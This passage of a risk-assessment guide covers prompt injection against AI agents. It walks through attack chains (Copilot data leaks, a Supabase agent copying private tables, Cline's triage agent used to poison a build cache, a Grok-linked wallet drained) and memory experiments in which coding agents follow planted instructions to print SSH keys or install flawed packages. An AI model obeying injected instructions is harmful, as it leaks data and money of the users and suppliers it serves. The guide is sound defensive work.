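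EchoLeak was possible because Copilot could load outsiders' mail alongside internal documents, and its web page could load images automatically. Microsoft had restricted those images to approved addresses, but one of its own services on the approved list would pass requests to outside servers. Ravia reports that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* described another way to make Copilot leak data, which required a user to click a link. That attack was also a demonstration, and Microsoft fixed the flaw behind it. A customer therefore has reason to keep data leaks on its list of possible outcomes even after the vendor fixes a particular flaw.

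Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes a team called General Analysis on another demonstration, involving the database company Supabase. In the team's scenario, a developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains an injection. The agent can read private tables as well as the tickets, and it copies private data into a ticket that the attacker can see. It needs no mail or web tool to do this because it can write to the database.

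The permission that mattered most was the agent's database login. General Analysis says that this login bypassed row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user can see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that the rules stayed in force and that the agent had higher privileges. Either way, the rules did not restrict the agent, so the potential harm is the same. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It offers a read-only mode, which would have prevented the agent from writing data into the ticket, but it still considers injection the main concern in that mode and advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data.

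The Cline case was more than a demonstration. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about 5 million installs. In December 2025 its developers added an AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands while reading it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

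The agent could read the code, which was public, and write to the problem reports, but Willison (2026) points out that it could not reach the secrets used to publish new releases. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the process that built a test version every night, and that process held publishing credentials. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) showed that an attacker could use the agent to plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly build to load them, and steal the credentials, which could also publish ordinary releases. Someone who looked only at the agent's direct access might have expected nothing worse than spam and a stolen API key, so the worst-case rule has to cover everything an attacker can reach through the agent's tools.

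Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful response until he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour, but deleted the wrong credential when replacing its credentials. On 17 February, someone used the credential that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. The only change was an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data.

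This probably began with a prompt injection. Khan had found signs that someone tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but could not establish that they got in through the agent. The harm was small because whoever published the release chose to add something harmless. They could have used the same credential to deliver malware to everyone who installed that version.

In May 2026, an attacker stole cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr, a trading service, had created the wallet automatically, as it does for every account on the social network X that interacts with it. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked Bankr's transfer tools, then used a coded message to get a transfer authorised. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked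 Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the theft at 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000.

Bankr's founder said that 80% of the funds were returned and that the rest was still under discussion, which leaves $30,000 to $40,000 missing at those prices. The decisive permission was the ability to transfer funds, which a stranger could enable by sending a gift. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that the recovery depended on coordination after the transfer, not on limits set beforehand. A company that used the final loss to estimate its own exposure would be assuming that a thief would return most of the money.

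### Rating each outcome

Security teams often rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, although both described a flaw that an outsider could exploit over a network without any action by the user. Neither score measures what a particular company would lose, because that depends on which documents its Copilot could read.

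The severity of a flaw also depends on the customer's settings. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could trigger the assistant's built-in tasks and make it read the user's mail and documents. Manifold rated the flaw high by default and critical if the user had switched on a mode that let the assistant act without asking. The company therefore needs to rate outcomes for its own configuration. Five ratings cover most of what it will need later.

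**Size** is the amount of money, the number of records or the length of an outage. Where possible, the company should convert it to money using its own figures, such as its average payment run or what it paid its lawyers after the last incident. If it can't justify a precise figure, it should give a range.

**Reversibility** depends on what the agent did. The company can restore changed records from a backup if it knows which ones changed. A bank may be able to recall a payment soon after the agent sends it. The company can't take back a price list that an outsider has read, so leaks deserve the lowest rating for reversibility even when they do little harm at first.

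**Time to discovery** often determines how much a company loses. A company that notices a theft on the first day may lose one payment, but it may lose dozens if the same method runs for a month. Some attacks are also hard for the company to see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration in which an email caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send out data from the user's inbox. The agent sent the data from the service's own computers, so the company's browser and device logs might contain no trace of it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

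**The number of people affected** can be far larger than the number who use the agent. Only a few maintainers used Cline's sorting agent, but an attacker could have gone through it to get credentials that put millions of developers at risk.

**Whether outsiders bear the harm** needs its own rating because the person who accepts the risk may not suffer from it. If the invoice agent leaks suppliers' bank details, thieves can use them to deceive the suppliers or their other customers. Those people never agreed to the deployment and gain nothing from cheaper invoice processing. An estimate of the company's own costs will leave out much of their loss.

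### How an agent differs from a stolen login

Estimates based on companies' experience with stolen passwords can understate how quickly an attacker could do harm through an agent. A thief who steals a clerk's password has to log in, work out what the account can do and choose a target, which takes time and may raise alarms. An agent is already connected to its tools and able to use them, so once an attacker gives it a goal, it can carry out several steps before anyone looks. In Cline's case, Khan found that an attacker could fill the shared cache and plant the new files within minutes, during a single run of the agent.

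An injection may also work on every copy of an agent, whereas a stolen password works for one account. Any outsider could email a Copilot user, and Ravia thinks it very likely that every organisation using Copilot was at risk from EchoLeak until Microsoft fixed it. A fraudster could send one false invoice to thousands of companies that use the same invoice-processing product. This makes small companies worth attacking, even though it doesn't increase what each company loses to a single payment. It could also slow recovery, since the vendor, the banks and the investigators would be dealing with thousands of victims at once.

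Agents also connect systems that people tend to keep apart. A thief who steals a clerk's mail password can get into the clerk's mail, but still needs a way into the payment system. The invoice agent has access to both, and can use what it finds in one as input to the other.

A stolen login is in one respect more dangerous than a prompt injection, because it gives a human thief time to explore and improvise. A single injection often has to work without feedback, and its effect normally ends with the session, though persistent memory can make it last longer.

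### Instructions that persist in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions about the user's preferences, earlier decisions and how to do recurring tasks. If an injected instruction gets into those notes, the agent may read it again every time it starts. McKerchar compares this to a backdoor, a hidden way back into a system. Changing passwords or deleting the email that contained the instruction doesn't remove it from the notes.

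*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do once such an instruction is in place. The researchers built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with notes on coding and personal finance and a small programming project. They tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with two models each. They planted one of three instructions in the agent's files and gave the agent an ordinary task that did not mention the instruction.

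The first instruction was to add code that would read and print the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. The second was to install an old software package with known security flaws. The third was to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about finance. The researchers ran each combination ten times, and the table shows the share of runs in which the agent followed the instruction. The last column comes from a longer test, described below.

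| Model | Key-reading code | Flawed package | Credit card | Instruction still present after three sessions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73% |

The two stronger models never added the key-reading code, but they usually installed the flawed package. Installing a particular version of a package is routine in software work, so little about the instruction suggested an attack. Paying invoices is just as routine for the invoice agent, so a request to pay a supplier $40,000 might succeed even if a request to send out every password fails.

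GPT-5.2's 0% for the package is only partly reassuring, because the model treated the instruction as legitimate even though it did not run the installation itself. In one case, it copied the instruction into the file that the agent loads at the start of every session and told the user to install the package.

In the longer test, the agent worked on a related task, then an unrelated one, then another related one, keeping its files throughout. Haiku added the key-reading code in 60% of the first sessions and 100% of the last. Gadgil and colleagues explain that the model became less suspicious after seeing the code it had already written. Opus refused every time, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of every run. With the credit card instruction, Opus typically warned the user and asked whether to delete it. That is reasonable, but if the user ignores the question, a weaker model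 may read the same file later.

The researchers also planted two different instructions in sequence. Opus carried out the attacks least often, in 18% of sessions on average, but both instructions were still in its memory at the end of 93% of its runs. GPT-5.2 carried out the attacks in 23% of sessions and kept both instructions in only 23% of runs. An agent that refuses an attack may therefore still have the planted instructions in its memory.

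The percentages are rough because each combination was run only ten times. An agent that followed an instruction a quarter of the time would still refuse all ten times in about 6% of experiments. Haiku's rate for the key-reading code was 80% in the first experiment and 60% in the opening session of the longer one, although the conditions were the same. Each instruction was also in a different file, which may partly explain the differences between columns.

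The experiment's largest limitation is that Gadgil and colleagues put the instructions in memory themselves. They tried to make the agents save the instructions by showing them hostile outside content, but this didn't work reliably. The experiment is therefore a reason to raise the estimate of harm once an instruction is in memory, but it doesn't show that an email could easily put one there. A user might also introduce one by copying a configuration file from a forum, and Gadgil and colleagues cite a campaign in which malicious skills altered agents' memory files.

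If the company let the invoice agent keep notes on each supplier, an injection could add a false note that one supplier had changed banks. The agent might then send every later payment meant for that supplier to the wrong account, long after the session in which it read the original email. The risk owner should estimate the total loss until someone would check the notes, including the cost of checking them.

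### The invoice agent's three losses

The invoice company works from its own records because none of the published cases gives a figure it could use. The amounts and details below are invented. Each amount is the loss if an attack succeeds, so it does not depend on how often attacks succeed.

The first outcome is a fraudulent payment of $40,000. A thief sends a false invoice in the name of a real supplier, and the agent sends the money to the thief's account. The payment tool would accept a larger amount, but $40,000 is near the top of the company's normal range and would attract little attention. The company assumes it would recover none of the money.

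The second is a leak of supplier and payment records, in which the agent emails the records of 900 suppliers to an outsider. The company expects this to cost $600,000: $150,000 for investigators and lawyers, $50,000 for notifying suppliers, and $400,000 for settling claims from suppliers whom thieves deceive with the stolen details.

In the third, the attack spreads into the finance system and costs $5 million. The agent changes many suppliers' bank details, and the weekly payment run sends $3.5 million to the attacker. Because the company can't tell which other records the attacker altered, it shuts down the finance system for two weeks and restores it from backups. The investigation, repairs and disruption cost another $1.5 million.

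| Rating | Fraudulent payment | Leak of records | Spread into the finance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $40,000 | $600,000 | $5 million |
| Reversibility | Low once the thief has moved the money | None | Records recoverable, most of the money not |
| Time to discovery | Up to three months, at the next check of supplier statements | Months, or never | Less than a week, when unpaid suppliers complain |
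| People affected | A few accounts staff | 900 suppliers | Most suppliers and all finance staff |
| Harm to outsiders | Little | Fraud against suppliers and their customers | Late payment, which could ruin a small supplier |

The third figure depends heavily on how quickly the company discovers the attack. If it missed the first week's complaints and made another payment run of the same size, the loss would rise to $8.5 million. Similarly, false notes that persist could turn the first outcome into a series of $40,000 payments.

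A single attack could cause more than one of these outcomes. To avoid counting it twice, the company records each attack under its most expensive outcome and treats the $5 million as covering any leak in the same attack. The figures include only what the company would pay. If a thief used the leaked records to take $100,000 from a supplier that never made a claim, the $600,000 would not change, so the finance director has to record that harm separately.

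## Judging how likely an attack is to succeed

The three losses estimated for the invoice agent, an invented example, assume that an attack succeeds. The chance of that within a year depends on how many injections the agent reads and how often they work. If 1% of injections work and the agent reads two a year, the chance of a successful attack is about 2% a year. If it reads two a day, an attack will probably succeed within two months. Laboratory tests measure only how often injections work once the agent reads them, so the company needs other evidence to estimate how many to expect.

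### How often hostile content arrives

Most of the public evidence comes from the web. In a study published in April 2026, Google researchers searched an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. They concentrated on static sites such as blogs, forums and comment sections, and left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek explains that they looked for known injection patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. The remaining injections included pranks, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance for AI agents, attempts to keep agents away, and some malicious attacks.

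Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as reporting that prompt injections in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, they would triple in a year. But Google mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and who weren't using the advanced techniques that researchers had published. One page tried to make visiting agents delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought the attack was unlikely to work.

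A search for known patterns misses attacks worded in a new way, and those may be more dangerous. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners, contributors and attackers can all plant instructions in a page, so the owner's good reputation doesn't rule out an injection.

Counts of prompt injections also depend heavily on what the researchers include. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) examines a study in which 51.2% of the injections were in response headers, which a web server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Many agents receive only the text of a page, so these injections would never reach them. The researchers accepted matches in headers by rule, without reviewing them individually. Only 236 of the injections, or 1.5%, were plainly visible to a person reading the page.

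That study can't provide a rate for the whole web either. The researchers combined a sweep of the web archive with scanner snapshots already filtered for signs of injection, and trackr.live points out that they published no breakdown by source. The researchers call their count a lower bound.

None of these counts covers a company's mailbox. Unlike someone who puts a prank on a blog for any agent to find, someone who writes to an accounts department has chosen a target that pays invoices. Job applicants already hide white text in their CVs to influence screening software, so people use injections in documents when they have something to gain.

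A company's own records are a better guide. In the invented example, the invoice company searches last year's 24,000 supplier emails for hidden text and finds three with instructions addressed to AI systems, none of them about payments. Its records also show 20 ordinary attempts at invoice fraud. Those fraudsters could easily add an injection, and the company can't tell how many will. It therefore plans for a range from 2 hostile emails a year, if one fraudster in ten adds an injection, to 20, if all of them do.

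### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario pairs a task for the agent, such as summarising mail, with an attacker's harmful goal, such as getting the agent to forward the messages.

Whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario can change which model looks safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, includes tests in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. An attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. Two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two scenarios. Five succeeded against Claude Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better by attempts, and Opus 5 by scenarios. Anthropic attributes the difference in attempts to noise.

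The type of attacker matters even more. A fixed test uses the same attacks on every model, which makes models easy to compare, but those attacks are usually ones that worked on older models. An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack after seeing how the target responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) is the best-known demonstration of the difference. It tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one through automated search, reinforcement learning and human ingenuity. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Those defences and models are now old, but Anthropic cites the study in its 2026 card and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

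Finally, a test can measure the model alone or the model with its safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards include injection filters, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. An attack success rate measured without these filters is useful for comparing models, but it may overstate the risk for a product in which they are always on. If a company builds its own agent and doesn't get the same filters, a rate measured with them understates its risk.

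### A competition and the fixed test that came from it

The fixed test in Anthropic's card grew out of public competitions run by Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large one, in which participants tried to take over an agent without its user noticing. The paper has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. According to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. At least some attacks succeeded against each model.

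This is good evidence that people who keep trying will find something that works. But the participants averaged almost 600 attacks each and knew they were in a contest, so a company can't use the results to estimate what share of its hostile mail will succeed. Gray Swan also sells security testing, so it benefits when agents look vulnerable. Anthropic has the opposite interest when it publishes tests of its own models.

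To build the fixed test, Gray Swan removed duplicates from the submitted attacks and selected 1,804 that worked across many models. They cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer, with goals such as stealing data, destroying it or making a payment. Anthropic notes that models attacked during the competition tend to do worse on the test because competitors tailored attacks to them, so it reports only models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores then measure resistance to attacks developed on other models.

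Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. For Opus 5 the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection filters but tested the rival models as offered to the public, possibly with extra safeguards.

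### What happened when the attacker adapted

Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against the newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the results with the models' extended reasoning on. The fixed-test rows show the chance that an attacker has succeeded by a given attempt. The other rows show the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

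| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, after 1 attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Fixed set, after 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, first adaptive attacker | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 |
| The same, with injection filters | 2.05%, 18 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 |
| The same, with injection filters | 12.80%, 36 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
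| Operating a computer, adaptive attacker | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 |
| The same, with the strongest safeguards | 0%, 0 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

Unless a row mentions filters or safeguards, the models ran without injection filters. In all these tests, a separate safeguard could send a request to an older model, as it does in Anthropic's products.

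On the same 40 scenarios, one attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and another in 90.93%. Anthropic's Boris Cherny had called the model very hard to inject in July, in a remark quoted by Willison. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but worse against the stronger one. An attack's success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model.

The riskiest kind of work also differs between the tests, so someone who saw only the fixed set's results would have worried about the wrong agent. On the fixed set, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time after 15 attempts when it was operating a computer, its weak point, and 0.3% of the time when it was coding. Against the adaptive attackers, it did far worse at coding than at operating a computer.

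The invoice agent reads mail and calls a payment tool, so the closest match is the tool-use test, where no attack in the fixed set succeeded within 15 attempts. But Anthropic reports adaptive tests, which are stronger, only for coding and for operating a computer. The coding results are a reason not to rely on the reassuring tool-use figure.

Filters helped by very different amounts. Against Fable 5.1, they cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but an attacker with 200 tries still got through in almost every scenario (36, down from 38 without filters). With Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, the same filters reduced the stronger attacker's success rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%. A risk owner therefore shouldn't estimate the effect of filtering by subtracting a standard percentage from a model's unfiltered rate.

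### Is the stronger attacker realistic?

Anthropic says its adaptive tests deliberately favor the attacker, and calls the stronger version a stress test that does not represent the threats it expects in practice. One reason is that the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent. The other is that the attacker gets 200 attempts in each scenario, while in practice every attempt adds to the risk of being noticed.

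Both reasons are fairly convincing for an agent a company has built for its own use. A stranger writing to the invoice agent wouldn't know its instructions, its tools or the format of the payment records, and might learn from a failed email only that no money arrived.

They are weaker for a product that thousands of companies use. A fraudster could subscribe to it, practise on their own account until an attack worked, and then email the other customers. Each victim would see only one attempt, however many the fraudster had practised. The fraudster might not even need to practise on the exact model, since Gray Swan's first attacker had trained only on older ones. And the risk of being noticed won't deter attackers if the company never looks at failed attacks.

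The 12.80% figure helps in judging whether the company could tolerate an attacker who had practised, but it does not mean that one in eight hostile emails will succeed. The fixed-set result of 0.1% is closer to the success rate a copied attack might have, and it is a useful guide only while attackers keep reusing old attacks.

### Why repeated attempts are hard to predict

A supplier may quote the success rate for one attempt, while the company wants to know what happens after many. The usual formula starts from the chance *p* that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, so if all the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

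$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 1%, this formula gives a 10% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and 63% after 100. It is useful for showing how a small rate can become a large one, but published results rarely keep matching it as attempts increase.

The table compares the formula's predictions with results from four Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures, for an agent operating a computer without safeguards, come from VentureBeat. Both are older models, included only to check the formula.

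| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, fixed set of 2026 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1, first coding attacker | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 77.5% |

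In the last row, the formula gives a chance of about 4 in a billion that all 200 attempts on a scenario fail. By that estimate, attacks should have succeeded in all 40 scenarios, but in nine of them every attempt failed.

The formula fails because scenarios differ. Suppose that attacks never work in half the scenarios and work 20% of the time in the other half. The average is 10% per attempt, and the formula predicts that an attacker with 200 attempts will succeed everywhere. In fact the attacker will succeed in half the scenarios and nowhere else. More generally, if scenario *i* has its own rate *p<sub>i</sub>* and the average rate is *p̄*, then

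$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

The two sides are equal only for a single attempt or when every scenario has the same rate. Otherwise, putting an average rate into the formula overstates the number of scenarios in which an attack will succeed, usually by more when the rates vary more between scenarios.

A real deployment is much more like a single scenario than the average of 40. In Fable 5.1's test, about 741 of 8,000 attempts succeeded. All of them were in 31 scenarios, where 12% of attempts succeeded, and none were in the other nine. A few dozen attempts would probably be enough if the invoice agent were like a typical one of the 31, but persistence would gain the attacker little if it were like one of the nine. The average of 9.26% describes neither case well, and only a test of the invoice agent itself could show which one applies.

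The formula's estimate can also be too low. It assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an adaptive attacker learns, so a success rate measured on first attempts understates the rate for later ones. Attempts against different companies also aren't independent when the companies all use the same product, because an email that fools one copy of an agent may well fool the others. A vendor with a thousand customers might go a long time without any successful attacks and then have hundreds in a day.

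Rounding also matters when rates are this small. Using Fable 5.1's published rate of 0.1%, the formula predicts 1.5% after 15 attempts on the fixed set, well above the 1.0% observed. Anthropic also gives the underlying counts, five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. Using that rate, the formula predicts 1.05%, so the discrepancy came mostly from rounding. This closer match is only weak evidence for the formula, because five successes are too few to show whether some scenarios are much weaker than others.

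### What a clean result allows

In the browser test, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios when Fable 5.1 ran with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which combine the injection filters with a check on the agent's actions. The true success rate may still be above zero.

Suppose instead that the true rate is *q*, meaning that attacks would succeed in that share of all similar scenarios. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* scenarios is then (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

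$$(1-q)^{110} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/110} \approx 2.7\%$$

Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios is a convenient approximation, and it also gives 2.7% here. The clean result is therefore consistent with a true success rate of zero, but also with attackers succeeding in about one scenario in 37.

Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario. A bound of 0.27% based on all 1,100 attempts would be wrong, because attempts on the same scenario are not independent evidence. If a scenario resists attack, later attempts on it add little.

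The calculation also assumes that the 110 scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will face. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them on newer models. The 2.7% therefore applies to browser attacks of that kind, and no statistical method can extend it to an attacker who develops new attacks against the current safeguards, or to an agent that reads invoices.

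A single successful attack would not change the estimate much. Fable 5, the previous model, failed in one of the 110 scenarios with the same safeguards, so its true failure rate could be as high as 4.2%. That result is too close to Fable 5.1's to show that the newer model is safer, although Fable 5.1 also did better without safeguards, failing in 10 scenarios compared with Fable 5's 18.

### How quickly the figures go out of date

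Scores on tests with the same name can differ because the test has changed. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed test. By September, Anthropic was reporting 4.8% for the same model. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and began including requests rerouted to older models. Opus 5's July score is therefore not directly comparable with another model's September score.

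Gray Swan also found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used the models' extended reasoning. In the corrected results, attacks on Opus 5 while it was operating a computer succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning on and 3.57% with it off, about 20 times as often. A company that turns reasoning off to save money therefore can't rely on attack success rates measured with it on.

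The models also change. Three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported injection test, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. But the stronger coding attacker succeeded in nine out of ten attempts against Opus 5, so a model could be considerably more resistant and still be easy to attack.

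The trend extends to cheaper models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work that a company might choose for processing invoices. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The Fable 5.1 results still show how much the testing method matters, but a company that plans to run Fable 5.2 or Haiku 5.5 should not use them in its risk assessment as if they described its own model.

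For OpenAI's models, it matters how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low success rate for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for attacks made through tools and outside content. The invoice agent's attackers would use supplier emails, so the chat figure is the wrong one to quote. OpenAI has since released newer models, which need their own figures.

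### Testing the deployment itself

Since published results depend so much on the attacker, the settings and the task, the company should test its own agent before approving it. It should run the test on a copy of the deployment with invented records and a payment tool that is not connected to a bank. Everything else should match what will go live, including the model version, standing instructions, reasoning settings and filters.

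The scenarios come from the map of what the agent can read, reach and change. Each pairs an input outsiders can write to with a harmful outcome, such as a supplier's email that leads to a payment, or a price list that leads to an edited bank account. Some attacks should look like routine business, because Gadgil and colleagues found that strong models refused an obviously dangerous instruction but often followed one that resembled ordinary work. Some should contain a false statement instead of an instruction, such as a note that the finance manager has approved new bank details.

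Testers can start with known attacks, which take little effort and will expose an agent that is plainly unfit. They should then have time to adapt their attacks to the agent. This second part is worth running twice, first showing the testers only what a stranger would see, such as whether a reply arrives, and then letting them see everything the agent does. The difference between the two results indicates roughly how much the company is protected by what attackers don't know about the agent. That protection could disappear if an employee left with a copy of the agent's instructions.

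The company should judge whether an attack succeeded by the agent's tool calls, not by what the agent tells the user, because Lan and colleagues found that the visible reply usually gave no sign of a leak. It should record separately whether the model requested a harmful action and whether the surrounding software blocked it. For example, if an injection makes the agent request a payment but a limit stops it, a company that records only "no loss" won't know that the same attack could succeed if someone later raised the limit.

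The test should also include ordinary invoices, because otherwise an agent that rejects every supplier email would score perfectly. The people who tune the filters should not see all of the scenarios in advance, or they may end up with filters that catch the attacks in the test but few others.

The number of scenarios determines how much a clean result can establish.

| Scenarios tested, all without a success | Highest true rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
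|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 110 | 2.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A small company can write 20 scenarios in an afternoon, which is enough to catch a badly configured agent. Almost no company will write 2,995 scenarios that differ meaningfully, so a claimed attack success rate below 0.1% is suspect unless the supplier can explain where the scenarios came from.

In the invented example, the invoice company writes 100 scenarios and makes five attempts in each, with the filters on. Four of the 500 attempts (0.8%) succeed, all in two scenarios that involve a polite request to update a supplier's bank details. By the same reasoning as for a clean result, if attacks succeed in two of 100 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as 6.2% of scenarios. The company keeps both the observed figure and the upper bound, and marks the two scenarios for attention when it chooses its controls.

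### What to ask a supplier

VentureBeat reported in February that Anthropic had broken down its results for Opus 4.6 by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards, so it is reasonable to expect the same detail from a supplier. The results varied widely. Attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer, by the 200th attempt they had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

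A supplier that builds on someone else's model may simply pass on the model maker's figures. These questions help to establish whether the figures apply to the product on offer:

- **Which model version and settings did you test?** The answer should match what the customer will run, including the reasoning settings and any older model that takes over some requests.
- **Did the attackers adapt, and to what?** A result from a fixed set should come with its date and the models on which people developed the attacks. For an adaptive test, the customer needs to know how long the attackers trained and whether they could practise on the product.
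- **What is the rate by attempts and by scenarios, and how many attempts did each scenario get?** If the supplier gives only one rate, it may have chosen the more flattering one. The raw counts also let the customer calculate how much a clean result proves.
- **Which safeguards were on, and will they be on for us?** For example, Anthropic's Claude Cowork product always runs injection filters, but a customer using the same model through another supplier should not assume that it gets them.
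- **Did the test include agents that do our kind of work?** Results for browsing or coding may be a poor guide to an agent that reads mail and makes payments.
- **What counted as a success?** An attack that changes the wording of a summary and one that sends money should not carry the same weight. Anthropic says it checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found them all in low-severity scenarios, which makes its 2.64% less alarming for Fable 5.1.
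- **How many legitimate tasks failed with the safeguards on?** Without this figure, the customer can't tell whether the product resists attacks while doing the job, or resists them partly by refusing to do it.

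## Choosing controls and what each one costs

Some controls limit the harm an attack can do, while others make a successful attack less likely. A structural control, such as a missing permission or a payment cap, is a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. Filtering controls work only some of the time, and they include model training and classifiers that look for injected instructions.

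David C wants designers to concentrate on structural controls, because filtering can't make a model reliably separate instructions from data. The NCSC published similar interim guidance in August 2026. According to Heaton's summary of it, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026), organisations should decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing any technical control, and should not rely on the model's own safety features.

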